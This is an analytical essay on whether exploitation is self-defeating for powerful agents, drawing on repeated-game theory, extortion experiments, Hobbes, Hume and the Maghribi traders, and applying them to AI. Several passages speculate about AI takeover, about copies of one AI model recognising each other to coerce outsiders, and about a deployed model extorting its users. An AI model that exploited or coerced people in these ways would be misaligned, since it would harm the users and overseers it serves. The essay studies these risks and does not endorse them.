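# Does exploiting others undermine a powerful agent's long-run success?

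## The claim and the terms needed to test it

The view that exploiting other people is bad for the exploiter goes back at least to Plato. In the *Republic*, Socrates tries to show that an unjust man does worse than a just one even if nobody catches him. Later writers made the more practical argument that an exploiter ends up with less of what it wanted than if it had behaved better, because it provokes retaliation, loses partners, ruins the people it lives off or weakens internally. People have said this of tyrants, slave-owners, empires and parasites, and they now say it of AI systems.

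The claim has three versions of different strengths, and much of the disagreement about it comes from people defending different versions. The universal version is that exploitation always leaves the exploiter worse off. A single exploiter that was never worse off for it would refute this version, and possible examples are easy to find.

The tendency version holds that exploitation usually backfires because competition eliminates exploiters. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) consider the argument that nobody needs to design AI for cooperation, because users will abandon uncooperative systems, regulators will reject them or more cooperative rivals will outcompete them. They reply that selection produces cooperation only where partners meet repeatedly and can identify one another, where reputation and punishment work, and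 where selection acts before the damage accumulates. Cooperation through markets also needs low transaction costs, well-defined rights and manageable side effects. They argue that AI deployment breaks several of these conditions, since interactions are often anonymous or pass through intermediaries, and a developer can retrain a system or deploy it through a shell that hides who is accountable. Their position paper argues this without measuring it, but the form of the reply seems right.

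It also moves the discussion to the conditional version of the claim, that exploitation is self-defeating when certain stated conditions hold. This is the weakest of the three versions and by far the most useful, because anyone who wants to apply a conclusion about people or animals to AI can check whether the conditions also hold for AI.

### What counts as exploitation

Philosophers mostly use "exploitation" as a term of blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them, though the word also has a neutral sense, as when a chess player exploits a weakness in an opponent's defence. Philosophers disagree about what makes an advantage unfair, but we shouldn't have to settle that before asking whether exploitation benefits the exploiter. This report therefore leaves fairness out of the definition and uses "exploitation"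 to mean using greater power to take from another party, or to impose terms that party would refuse if it could safely do so.

That definition leaves open whether the exploiter comes out ahead. If it didn't, the definition alone would answer this report's question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also counts someone as an exploiter if they gain unfairly from a victim but unforeseen losses then leave them worse off than before.

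Exploitation differs from hard bargaining, which is pressing for the best terms one can get from someone who can walk away. Suppose a man would sell his old television for $50 and a buyer would pay up to $100. If the buyer haggles him down to $55, the seller gets only $5 of the $50 gain, but he could have kept the television and been no worse off. Now suppose a stranger offers a bottle of water for $1,000 to a hiker lost in the desert. She pays because she would die without it, though she would have refused that price if she had enough water. The stranger is exploiting her even though she gets most of the gain from the trade, about 99.9% if she values her life at $1 million, so the division of the gain does not distinguish exploitation from hard bargaining.

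Some cases fall in between. Somebody who forgot lunch and pays too much for a sandwich could have refused and gone hungry for the afternoon. A weak position can also persist from one deal to the next. In a puzzle from the LessWrong forum discussion *if all trade is voluntary then what is exploitation*, two people get a pie only if both press a button. One of them is starving, and the other demands 90% of the pie. The starving person has to agree, and is starving again when a similar button appears the next day.

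Exploitation differs from harm by indifference. A factory that pollutes a river hurts the villagers downstream, but it makes no use of them, and its profits would be the same if the valley were empty. The economist John Roemer proposed a test that captures this difference. A relationship is exploitative if the stronger group dominates the weaker, and if the weaker group's withdrawal from society with its own labour and possessions would leave it better off and the stronger group worse off. (Roemer admitted that he had no clear account of dominance.) Feudal serfdom meets these conditions, at least if the lord's "protection" was worth nothing: the serfs would have kept their rents and their unpaid days of labour, and the lord would have lost both. The factory's relationship with the villagers does not, since the factory would lose nothing if they left. This matters later because a victim who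 supplies nothing has nothing to withhold. A powerful agent that seized the villagers' fields would be exploiting them, since it would be taking what they had. Poisoning the fields as a side effect of other activity would not be exploitation, and many of the mechanisms that might punish the seizure would not punish the poisoning.

Finally, exploiting a regularity means profiting from a predictable pattern in others' behaviour, whether or not this harms them. Trivedi and colleagues have this sense in mind when they call one-sided optimisation "self-undermining". They imagine three AI reservation services that make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants respond by overbooking, pricing algorithms adjust to the apparent demand, and fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables. The more a system exploits a pattern, the faster others adapt and the pattern disappears.

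This comparison is between a policy's performance on historical data and its performance once it is used among people who react to it, so it does not prove that exploitation defeats itself. A policy can do much worse than forecast and still outperform every less exploitative alternative. One of the problems the paper lists is that pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level without explicit communication, which benefits sellers at buyers' expense.

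### Whose loss

Writers on this subject often confuse three findings: that exploitation harms its victims, that it reduces the total payoff to everyone involved, and that it harms the exploiter. Only the third makes exploitation self-defeating, meaning that the exploiter ends up worse off, by its own goals and over its own time horizon, than it would under a less exploitative policy available to it.

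| Policy of the stronger party | Stronger party gets | Weaker party gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed dealing | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Exploitation that only transfers | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Exploitation that wastes but pays | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Exploitation that defeats itself | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The difficult case is the row where exploitation causes a net loss but still benefits the exploiter. The victim loses 3 and the exploiter gains 1, so together they lose 2, but the exploiter has no selfish reason to stop. A historian who shows that conquest impoverished a region has shown only that the weaker party lost, which happens in all three exploitation rows. To tell which row the conquest belongs in, the historian also needs evidence of what the conqueror gained or lost.

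Exploitation undermines an agent's success if it leaves the agent worse off than even-handed dealing would have, even if the agent is better off than before. An exploiter that rises from 3 to 4 has prospered, but if even-handed dealing would have brought it to 5, exploitation has left it 1 worse off.

### Power, goals and baselines

Power here means the ability to change what another party ends up with, including what it gets if it refuses. The exploiter's goal is whatever its choices serve, such as money, territory, offspring or a score in a game. Success is judged by that goal, so a king who cares more about glory than revenue can empty his treasury on a conquest and still succeed.

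The time horizon is how far ahead outcomes still count for the agent. Economists measure patience with the discount factor, δ. It lies between 0 and 1 and is the weight an agent puts on the next period relative to this one. A payoff of 10 three periods away is worth 10 × δ³ today, which is 7.29 for an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 and 1.25 for one with a discount factor of 0.5.

Patience gives an agent more reason to seize power, but also more reason to avoid provoking retaliation. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that only an agent with long-term goals has much reason to take over the world. Her example is a chess player with the clock running, who has no reason to leave and raise money for better play later if this one game matters most. But an agent with a short horizon also has little reason to worry about later retaliation, so it may commit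 petty theft even though it is unlikely to attempt conquest.

Whether a deal harms the weaker party depends on the point of comparison. The no-interaction baseline is what a party would have if the other did not exist. The disagreement point is what a party gets if bargaining fails, and it can be lower than the baseline. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) bases an argument about AI on this gap.

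Suppose a farmer living alone harvests 10 sacks of grain a year. A stronger neighbour then moves in with 20 sacks of his own, and he can burn 6 of the farmer's sacks without losing anything himself. If the two fail to agree, the farmer has 4 sacks and the neighbour has 20. These amounts are their disagreement points. Both can gain from a deal that prevents the fire. The mathematician John Nash's standard solution for such bargains is the split that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their disagreement points. When each party values every sack equally, they share the 6 saved sacks equally. The farmer keeps 7 sacks and hands over 3, so the neighbour ends up with 23.

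Both accept, since the farmer gets 7 sacks instead of 4 and the neighbour gets 23 instead of 20. Nothing burns, and the total is the same 30 sacks as before, but the farmer is still 3 sacks a year worse off than if the two had never met. He would do better if he could retaliate. If he could respond to the burning by making his neighbour lose 6 sacks, the neighbour's disagreement point would fall to 14, the deal would save 12 sacks, and the same rule would leave the farmer with all 10 of his sacks.

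### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The usual model for studying when decent behaviour is in an agent's own interest is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both betray, each gets 1. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player scores more by betraying whether the other cooperates (5 against 3) or betrays (1 against 0), so in a single round two self-interested players both betray and get 1 each, though both would prefer 3.

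Now let them play again and again, and suppose the partner cooperates until the first betrayal and never afterwards. The chapter *Repeated Games* has the name "grudger" for this strategy. Against a grudger, a player who always cooperates gets 3 in every round, a stream worth 3/(1−δ) today. A player who betrays at once gets 5 now and 1 in each later round, worth 5 + δ/(1−δ). Multiplying both by (1−δ) turns them into averages per round, 3 for the cooperator and 5 − 4δ for the betrayer. Cooperation therefore pays if

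δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

With a discount factor (δ) of 0.25, the betrayer averages 4 a round and does better than the cooperator, but the betrayer's average falls to only 2 when δ is 0.75. δ can also represent the chance of another round, in which case a value of 0.5 means an expected two rounds in all. That is not a demanding condition.

The most demanding assumption is that the betrayer earns only 1 per round once the partner stops cooperating. A powerful agent may do better than that alone. If it earns 2.5, the threshold for the discount factor rises to (5 − 3)/(5 − 2.5) = 0.8, and if it earns 3, no discount factor below 1 is high enough to sustain cooperation.

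Patience doesn't ensure an even split either. In this game, a result in game theory called the folk theorem implies that if the players are patient enough, any feasible pair of average payoffs above 1 each can arise in an equilibrium, meaning a pattern of play from which neither player gains by departing. Both players could average 3, or one could average more than 4 and the other barely more than 1. "Cooperation" also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary use. In the main example of *Repeated Games*, two construction firms bid for a city's contracts, and cooperating means that both bid high, which benefits the firms at the city's expense.

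### Six mechanisms, and the case of AI

Writers who think exploitation defeats itself appeal to six mechanisms. Victims who will deal with the exploiter again can retaliate. Partners can leave, and others who hear what happened can refuse to deal with the exploiter. People who expect to lose what they produce may produce less, leaving less to take. The weak can band together and resist, and rivals who fear they are next may join them. Within the exploiting group, habits of taking and deceiving can destroy the trust and honest information the group depends on. Finally, an exploiter that may one day meet someone stronger has reason to fear being treated as it has treated others.

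Some of the losses from exploitation are sanctions, which others impose on an exploiter by punishing, leaving, excluding or removing it. Lost output can occur without anyone imposing it. How much lost output harms the stronger party varies with its dependence, meaning how much of its success would disappear without what the weaker party supplies.

The question matters for AI because training may produce a badly aligned system. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's goals include the interests of the people it affects. If exploiting others undermined any capable agent's long-run success, even a badly aligned AI would have reason to treat people well in order to achieve its own goals. Mohseni finds that economists, heads of AI companies and legal scholars have expressed versions of the hope that exchange can substitute for alignment.

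Grace defends a more modest claim, that incentives keep an agent's behaviour acceptable across a range of goals probably wider than the range of human values. She bases this on the observation that particularly evil people do nothing too objectionable most of the time, because it is not in their interests. She guesses that the range is smaller for more capable creatures such as advanced AIs. She also points out that people have so far kept the trouble caused by corporations more or less under control, even though corporations pursue their own goals with far more ability than any individual. She grants that this may be partly because corporations are made of people.

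She also observes that taking over the world would be an absurdly inefficient way to achieve almost any human goal. She thinks that an AI would probably find takeover easier, but that the usual arguments leave open whether it would be easier by enough to be the AI's best option, which is an empirical question.

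## Retaliation by the victim in repeated dealings

A victim who deals with its exploiter again can retaliate. The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied this in two computer tournaments, published in the early 1980s, in which programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. A very simple program called tit-for-tat won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* reports that Axelrod found successful programs never betrayed first, retaliated when betrayed, forgave a partner who reformed, and behaved in ways that were easy to read.

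Tit-for-tat cannot outscore its partner in any match, because it betrays only in response to a betrayal. It won on total points by getting partners to cooperate, while more aggressive programs got stuck in mutual betrayal. Whether exploitation defeats itself also depends on the exploiter's total, so its lead over its victim is weak evidence of whether it chose well.

Tit-for-tat handles mistakes badly. If one of two players using it betrays by accident, the other retaliates in the next round, and they keep alternating betrayals. Each then averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3, and one more accident can leave them both betraying in every round for 1. Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, modelled players on a network mathematically and found that repetition stopped favouring cooperation once players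 who react mechanically to a partner's last move made any errors. Tit-for-tat's success in Axelrod's tournaments also depended on which other strategies had entered. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in every setting.

### Why repetition alone does not favour fairness

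Under the folk theorem, patient players can sustain very unequal outcomes as well as even ones. Suppose the stronger player betrays in every second round while the weaker always cooperates, and both will betray forever if either departs from this pattern. The stronger player averages 4 per round and the weaker 1.5. The weaker player could betray in a round when the other cooperates and collect 5 instead of 3, but it would then get only 1 in each later round, so it does better to keep submitting if its discount factor is at least about 0.84. The threat of permanent betrayal, which can protect an even split, protects an exploitative one in this case, and the victim submits because it is patient.

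Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, point out that the folk theorem doesn't predict which equilibrium players will reach. They simulated 2,500 learners, each repeatedly adjusting its strategy in whatever direction most improved its own payoff. When all of them learned at the same rate, the population ended in constant betrayal. It ended in a forgiving form of tit-for-tat, with nearly the best possible payoffs for everyone, when their learning rates varied enough. The learners were selfish in both cases, so the difference came entirely from how they adapted.

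### Extortion strategies

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that one player in a repeated game can impose a fixed relation between the two players' long-run average payoffs, whatever the other does (restated in Dimou and McAvoy, *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, 2025). An extortion strategy uses this power to make the extortioner's surplus over 1, the payoff for mutual betrayal, a fixed multiple of the victim's surplus. Press and Dyson described this as "a unilateral claim to an unfair share of rewards" (quoted in *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief*, 2013).

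Take an extortioner who wants three times the victim's surplus. It needs to remember only the last round, and it cooperates in the next one with these probabilities:

| Last round | Extortioner got | Victim got | Extortioner's surplus minus three times the victim's | Chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | −4 | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0 | 5 | −13 | 1/2 |
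| Only the victim cooperated | 5 | 0 | +7 | 7/26 |
| Both betrayed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth column shows how many points each outcome leaves the extortioner ahead of or behind its target. The extortioner changes its move with probability 1/26 per point. After mutual cooperation it is 4 points behind, so it switches to betrayal with probability 4/26 and cooperates again with probability 11/13. If it cooperated alone, it is 13 points behind and switches to betrayal with probability 13/26. If it betrayed alone, it is 7 points ahead and switches to cooperation with probability 7/26.

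The number of times a player switches to cooperation and the number of times it switches away can differ by at most one, so over a long game the two balance. The points ahead and the points behind must therefore balance too, and the extortioner's average surplus is exactly three times the victim's, however the victim plays. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a general proof along these lines. It is simpler than the original proof, which used determinants and gave "zero-determinant" strategies their name.

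If the victim always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds. It averages 41/11, or about 3.73, and the victim averages 21/11, or about 1.91. Larger demands raise the extortioner's average further against such a victim. By the general formulas in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012), an extortioner that demands ten times the victim's surplus averages 4.13, and the victim averages 1.31.

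The victim has other options, and they change the result a great deal. Here is how the threefold demand fares against several of them.

| Victim's policy | Extortioner averages | Victim averages |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Cooperate at random in two-thirds of rounds | 3.00 | 1.67 |
| Cooperate at random in half of rounds | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Repeat the last move if it earned 3 or 5, otherwise change it (win-stay, lose-shift) | 2.36 | 1.45 |
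| Tit-for-tat, constant betrayal, or the same extortion strategy | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A victim who cares only about its own payoff should give in completely, because any other policy lowers that payoff. But for each point the victim gives up by resisting, the extortioner loses three. Against a victim who cooperates at random, the extortioner beats the 3 points per round it would get from steady mutual cooperation only if the victim cooperates in more than two-thirds of rounds. Whether extortion backfires therefore depends on how much of its own payoff the victim will give up to resist.

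All of this assumes a very long game in which later rounds count as much as early ones. Dimou and McAvoy note that a player can impose fewer such relations as players put less weight on the future.

### Extortioners who meet each other

A successful strategy attracts imitators, but extortioners do badly against each other. They soon reach mutual betrayal, after which neither ever cooperates, and each earns 1 point per round from then on. Players using win-stay, lose-shift earn 3 points per round with one another. A lone extortioner among them earns 2.36, so others have little reason to copy it, even though it outscores every partner it meets.

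Adami and Hintze tested this reasoning on a strategy closely related to extortion, which holds any opponent's average payoff at 2. It beat win-stay, lose-shift in every match, by about 2.45 to 2, but still died out, whatever share of the population it started with. In a simulation of 1,024 players whose strategies could mutate, a population that began with only this strategy evolved into a generous, cooperative one over about 500 generations. For extortion itself, they relied on algebra, showing that other strategies can invade a population of extortioners because extortioners earn so little from each other.

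Adami and Hintze also found that coercive players can avoid this problem if they recognise their own kind, cooperate among themselves and coerce everyone else. Against players who always betray, such a group takes over once it makes up more than a fifth of the population. They expect the advantage to be short-lived, as other strategies evolve to defeat the recognition. But copies of a single AI model might recognise each other more easily than evolving organisms would, and might be harder for outsiders to imitate.

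In simulations by Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, extortioners were never the most common type, but they helped cooperation get started. An extortioner does no worse than the others in a population of constant betrayers, so extortioners can spread there by chance. Once betrayers are rare, the strategy "win-stay, lose-shift" takes over. It has the advantage over extortioners in any population larger than one plus the size of the demand, which for a threefold demand means more than four players. When the simulated players could use any rule based on the last round, selection favoured extortion only in populations of about ten or fewer.

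Work by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin in 2013 supported the same conclusion. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) summarises their finding that evolution in well-mixed populations favours generous strategies. Like an extortionate player, a generous player imposes a fixed relation between the two payoffs, but its own payoff never exceeds its partner's.

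These results are evidence against extortion as a strategy for a whole population. They are much weaker evidence about a single powerful agent, or a small class of them, that deals only with weaker parties. Hilbe and colleagues modelled that case too, with hosts and the microbes inside them as two separate populations. When both evolved at the same speed, neither could extort the other. When the microbes evolved faster, they gained at first, but the hosts later evolved extortion strategies and took more than 90% of the surplus.

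The side that adapted more slowly won because it kept to its strategy. An extortioner that adapts quickly will notice that its victims now always cooperate, start betraying them in every round, and lose their cooperation. This suggests that a deployed AI model could have the slower side's advantage over its users, since its weights stay fixed while they adjust to it every day. But a developer who retrained the model whenever users complained would make it adapt quickly too.

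### People against extortionate programs

Real victims do not always take the best payoff on offer. Hilbe and colleagues had 60 biology students each play 60 rounds against one of four programs, two extortionate and two generous, without telling them that they faced a program. Mutual cooperation paid €0.30 a round, and the other payoffs were in the same proportions as above. Students would earn the most against any of the four programs by always cooperating.

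The extortionate programs outscored their human partners, as they must in theory. But they earned only €0.192 and €0.208 a round, while the generous programs earned €0.235 and €0.237. People cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with extortioners and 67.7% with generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing extortioners never cooperated, compared with one person out of 30 facing generous programs. Against the stronger extortioner, which made the threefold demand worked through above, a person who resisted by cooperating 10% less lost 1.1 cents a round and reduced the program's earnings by 2.9 cents.

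More than half of the participants said that concern for equality affected their decisions. Full cooperation with an extortioner is the victim's most profitable choice, but it also leads to the most unequal result. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* reanalysed data from an experiment of this kind and casts doubt on whether selfish learning can fully explain how people adapt in repeated games.

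Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, then found that this resistance weakened when people knew they were playing a computer. They tested the same strong versions of the two strategies on 256 students, only some of whom knew this, in games of 60 or 500 rounds. When students did not know, generosity earned more at both lengths. When they did know, the two strategies earned about the same over 60 rounds, but over 500 rounds extortion averaged 2.943 and generosity 2.263.

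In that long game, people who knew their opponent was a machine gradually gave in, cooperating with the extortioner in 56% of the first 100 rounds and 76% of the last 100. Over the last 60 rounds the extortioner averaged 3.127, more than it would have earned from mutual cooperation. Wang and colleagues suggest that people care less about whether a machine treats them fairly, and that they need time to work out which choices earn more against a partly random strategy.

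The comparison somewhat overstates extortion's advantage. A generous program lets people take advantage of it, and neither experiment included a program such as tit-for-tat, which might have scored 3. Over the full 500 rounds, the extortioner scored just under 3. Still, people submitted when the relationship was long and they knew their opponent was a machine. Many people's dealings with AI systems already meet both conditions, so it would be unwise to count on resentment to protect them as it protected the students in the earlier experiment.

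### Victims who will not bend

Press and Dyson assume that the extortioner's strategy is fixed and the victim adapts. In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) studied the reverse case, in which the victim's strategy is fixed and the extortioner adapts. They looked for "unbending" strategies, against which an extortioner earns less the more it demands.

For example, a generous player might accept an average payoff that falls short of 3, the payoff from mutual cooperation, by twice as much as the extortioner's does. With a threefold demand, the extortioner averages 2.2, which is 0.8 short, and the generous player averages 1.4, which is 1.6 short. The extortioner would earn 2.33 with a twofold demand, 2.05 with a tenfold demand, and 3 with an even split. An extortioner who keeps adjusting its demand to raise its own payoff will therefore lower the demand until the split is even.

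While the victim holds out, it gets 1.4 instead of the 1.91 it would get by submitting completely. If the extortioner does not budge, a victim that adapts will therefore stop being unbending. In both cases, the party that does not adapt gets its way. Chen and Fu also let both sides adapt at various speeds, and found that fast-learning victims could still enforce fairness if they stayed partly unbending.

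Extortion is even less effective when taking destroys value. In one version of the game Chen and Fu studied, a lone betrayer gains 2 while the victim loses 3, and mutual betrayal leaves both at zero. An extortioner in this version earns less than a partner using win-stay, lose-shift, and demanding more increases the extortioner's losses.

Unbending players can also protect others. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) simulated them alongside unconditional cooperators and extortioners in a spatially structured population. The unbending players made cooperation much more resilient, and their share of the population stayed almost constant as the extortioners increased their demands.

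### Learning agents that extort each other

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which both sides adapt. The agents were small neural networks that read the whole history of a game before choosing each move. Training changes such a network's weights slowly, over many games, but the network can also adapt within a single game by responding to what it has seen so far, which researchers call in-context learning.

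Each game lasted 100 rounds. In each round, both players scored 1 if they cooperated and 0 if they betrayed each other. If only one betrayed, it scored 2 and its partner scored −1. A learning agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against simple players that each cooperated with a fixed, randomly chosen probability. It had to infer which kind of partner it faced from how that partner played. Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other under both training methods the team tried.

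To find out why, the team rebuilt the process in stages. They first trained an agent against only the simple players, and it learned to identify its opponent within a game and choose the most profitable reply. They then froze its weights and trained a new agent against it alone. The new agent learned extortion because the frozen agent adapted to its opponent and could be pushed into cooperating on unfair terms. With the team's own training method, the extortioner earned about 0.9 a round, slightly less than the 1 that each player earns from mutual cooperation. With a standard method, it earned about 1.25, more than it would have earned from mutual cooperation.

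Finally, the team took two agents that had learned to extort and trained them against each other. Each pushed the other towards more cooperation within a game, training reinforced the change, and both ended up cooperating. The result was less reliable with the standard training method because some pairs later fell back into mutual betrayal.

Cooperation also gave way to mutual betrayal when Weis and colleagues removed the simple players from the mixture, and when they told each agent whom it was playing. Their explanation is that the learning agents had no need to work out who their partner was, so they never learned to adapt within a game. Because neither agent adapted, neither could be extorted, and neither had a reason to stop betraying.

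The experiment gives some evidence that self-interested AI agents could learn to cooperate without being designed to. Weis and colleagues suggest that today's large models could learn to cooperate in the same way, because they learn in context and train on varied tasks, but the experiment tested only small networks in a game with two moves. The agents also had equal power. A person or weaker system that adapts to a powerful AI but can't shape it in return is in much the same position as the frozen agent, which never escaped exploitation.

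### When the victim cannot hit back

Wolfe and Plotkin's model shows how strong retaliation must be to make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose an agent loses *c* by cooperating and gains *b* when its partner cooperates. Let *r* be how much more likely the partner is to cooperate after a cooperation than after a betrayal. Cooperating a little more often is worthwhile only if the expected return, *b* × *r*, exceeds *c*, so *r* must be greater than *c*/*b*. If *c* is half of *b*, the partner's chance of cooperating must rise by more than 50 percentage points. If *b* is smaller than *c*, even tit-for-tat, with an *r* of 1, cannot make cooperation worthwhile. The threat of losing its victims' cooperation is therefore a weak deterrent to a powerful agent that gains little from it.

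The victim must also be able to withstand the losses that retaliation brings. The students who faced the threefold demand earned about 13 cents a round on average, when full cooperation would have earned them about 19. They could absorb that loss, but someone who depends on the exploiter for food or medical care may not be able to hold out long enough to change its behaviour. If the exploiter does not respond to losses, retaliation can make it poorer without making it fairer, so exploitation can continue even when it is self-defeating.

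For retaliation to work, the victim and the exploiter must also keep meeting. Sun and colleagues found that, for almost every kind of strategy they examined, a higher chance of another round made cooperation easier to sustain. Trivedi and colleagues point out that AI systems often deal with people anonymously or through intermediaries. This is a serious difficulty, because victims who cannot tell which system exploited them do not know which one to retaliate against.

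Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, weakened the victims' ability to retaliate. A central player played the repeated prisoner's dilemma with two partners at once for 60 rounds. In some groups, a fourth person sat idle and earned nothing, and after every ten rounds the central player could swap one of the partners for the idle person. Of the 29 central players who could swap partners, 13 behaved as extortioners, compared with one of the 17 who could not.

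Of the 29 players who could easily replace their partners, the 13 who extorted them earned 27.1 cents per interaction and the other 16 earned 22.1. The extorted partners got only 16.1 cents, and the few who tried to resist were mostly out of the game soon afterwards. Because players chose whether to extort, part of the difference in earnings may reflect their personalities or the partners they happened to have. Even the extortioners earned less than the 30 cents that full cooperation would have paid. Being able to replace a victim easily clearly made exploitation more tempting, but just over half of the players with that power still did not use it.

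The extortioner with the threefold demand cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds because the victim would otherwise have no reason to keep cooperating. If the extortioner loses nothing by replacing a victim who refuses, refusal hurts only the victim, who gives up the whole 1.91 per round. If the victim cannot refuse at all, the extortioner can betray in every round, averaging 5 and leaving the victim with 0. A more patient extortioner would do the same, because it gets 5 in every round instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation and suffers no later loss.

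## Reputation, exclusion and exit

A victim too weak to retaliate directly may still be able to warn others. If those others then refuse to deal with the exploiter, it loses partners it never harmed, which may hurt it far more than anything the victim could do alone.

### Hobbes and the Foole

Thomas Hobbes made the classic version of this argument in *Leviathan* (1651), in the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature*. He was answering the "Foole", an imaginary opponent who accepts that people make covenants (binding agreements) and that breaking one is unjust, but thinks injustice may sometimes be reasonable. The Foole reasons that each man is responsible for his own preservation and contentment, and so may break a covenant when that benefits him. He thinks this is most clearly reasonable when the prize would free a man from worrying about other people's power, as when he seizes a kingdom.

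Hobbes limits his reply to cases where the other party has already done its part, or where some power can force both to perform. He then relies on three premises:

1. A man who breaks his covenant shows others that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him.
2. No group that has united for its own defence will knowingly admit or keep such a man.
3. Nobody can hope to protect himself by his own strength or wit, without allies.

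Hobbes argues that someone who breaks covenants should expect the others to cast him out, and should expect to die as a result. Some get away with it, but only through other people's mistakes, which Hobbes says a man cannot reasonably rely on, so their success doesn't make the choice wise. He says much the same about seizing a kingdom, and adds that a successful usurper teaches others to try the same thing.

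This overlooks that people can often estimate how likely others are to make a mistake, and a bet at good odds is not reckless. Hobbes can reply that the stakes are life and death, so even a small risk outweighs most gains. But that reply works only if nobody can survive alone. Earlier in *Leviathan*, Hobbes supports this premise by arguing that people are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others. He adds that even if nature made people unequal, those who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms. But unless the strong need peace, this gives them no reason to offer equal terms.

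The argument would not apply to an agent that no alliance could threaten and that needed nobody's help. Today's AI systems are not in that position, since people build and power the machines they run on, but far more capable systems might be.

An agent can also exploit others without breaking an agreement. A stranger who charges a lost hiker $1,000 for water has promised her nothing. Hobbes covers this kind of behaviour with a separate rule that others should cast out a man who insists on keeping things they need and he doesn't.

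### The knave who cheats only when unseen

David Hume described a more careful opponent in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). His "sensible knave" follows honesty as a general rule, agreeing that it is the best policy, but makes an exception whenever a dishonest act would add a good deal to his fortune without seriously damaging society. He denies that others will find him out if he picks his moments. He can accept the rest of Hobbes's argument, since he wants to stay in society and profit from its trust.

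Suppose a merchant earns 10 a year from partners who trust him, and his discount factor is 0.9. Losing them all from next year onwards would cost him 90 in today's terms. A fraud that brings in an extra 20 is therefore worthwhile if the chance of exposure is below 20/90, or about 22%. Now suppose the chance is 10% and he commits the same fraud every year until someone catches him. He has a 65% chance of being caught within ten years, but his expected earnings are still about 158 in today's terms, compared with 100 for an honest merchant. Cheating may therefore be more profitable than honesty even if most cheats are eventually caught.

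Hume admits that anyone who finds the knave's reasoning persuasive will be hard to convince otherwise. His main reply is that honest people hate treachery and value their peace of mind, and that even a successful knave has given these up for "worthless toys and gewgaws". This reply gives an agent that doesn't want peace of mind no reason to be honest. Hume also observes that knaves overreach. They mean to cheat in moderation, meet a temptation they can't resist, and lose their reputation for good. Knavery would then be self-defeating by the knave's own standards, but this argument depends on a human weakness. An AI system that estimated the risk of exposure accurately and always acted on its estimate would not overreach in this way. One that had learned in training to take any reward within reach might overreach more than people do.

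### How exclusion worked among the Maghribi traders

Hobbes assumes that a group will expel a cheat, but expelling him can mean losing a useful partner, and people who lost nothing may not bother. The economist Avner Greif described a group that seemed to have overcome this problem. The Maghribis were Jewish traders from the Muslim lands west of Egypt who did business across the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A Maghribi in Old Cairo could save a great deal by having another Maghribi sell his goods in Palermo. But the agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference.

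Edwards and Ogilvie (2008) summarize Greif's account in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* before disputing it. According to Greif, the traders formed a "coalition" whose members hired only one another as agents and never hired anyone who had cheated a member. If a cheat later traded for himself, his agents could cheat him without harming their reputations.

In Greif's model, merchants refuse out of self-interest to hire an agent who has cheated others, even if he has never cheated them. An agent stays honest only if his pay and future work are worth more to him than what he could steal. A known cheat expects little future work, so he has less to lose, and a merchant would have to pay him more than an agent with a clean record to keep him honest.

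This system needed news of cheating to reach the whole group quickly and accurately. Two people who deal only with each other need much less information, because each only has to remember what the other did. For exclusion to deter cheating, the cheat also had to have poor alternatives. If the merchant in the example above could still earn 6 a year elsewhere, exclusion would cost him 36 instead of 90, and fraud would pay as long as his chance of being exposed was below about 56%.

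Edwards and Ogilvie argue that the coalition never existed. Almost everything historians know about the Maghribis comes from papers discarded in a synagogue storeroom in Old Cairo. Edwards and Ogilvie say these papers show traders taking disputes to Jewish courts and Muslim judges, and the authorities sending soldiers to make a debtor pay. Greif replied in *The Maghribi traders* (2012) that he had never denied that the traders used courts. He found that the works his critics cited as evidence of many lawsuits between merchants and agents described only four, none of them before a Muslim court.

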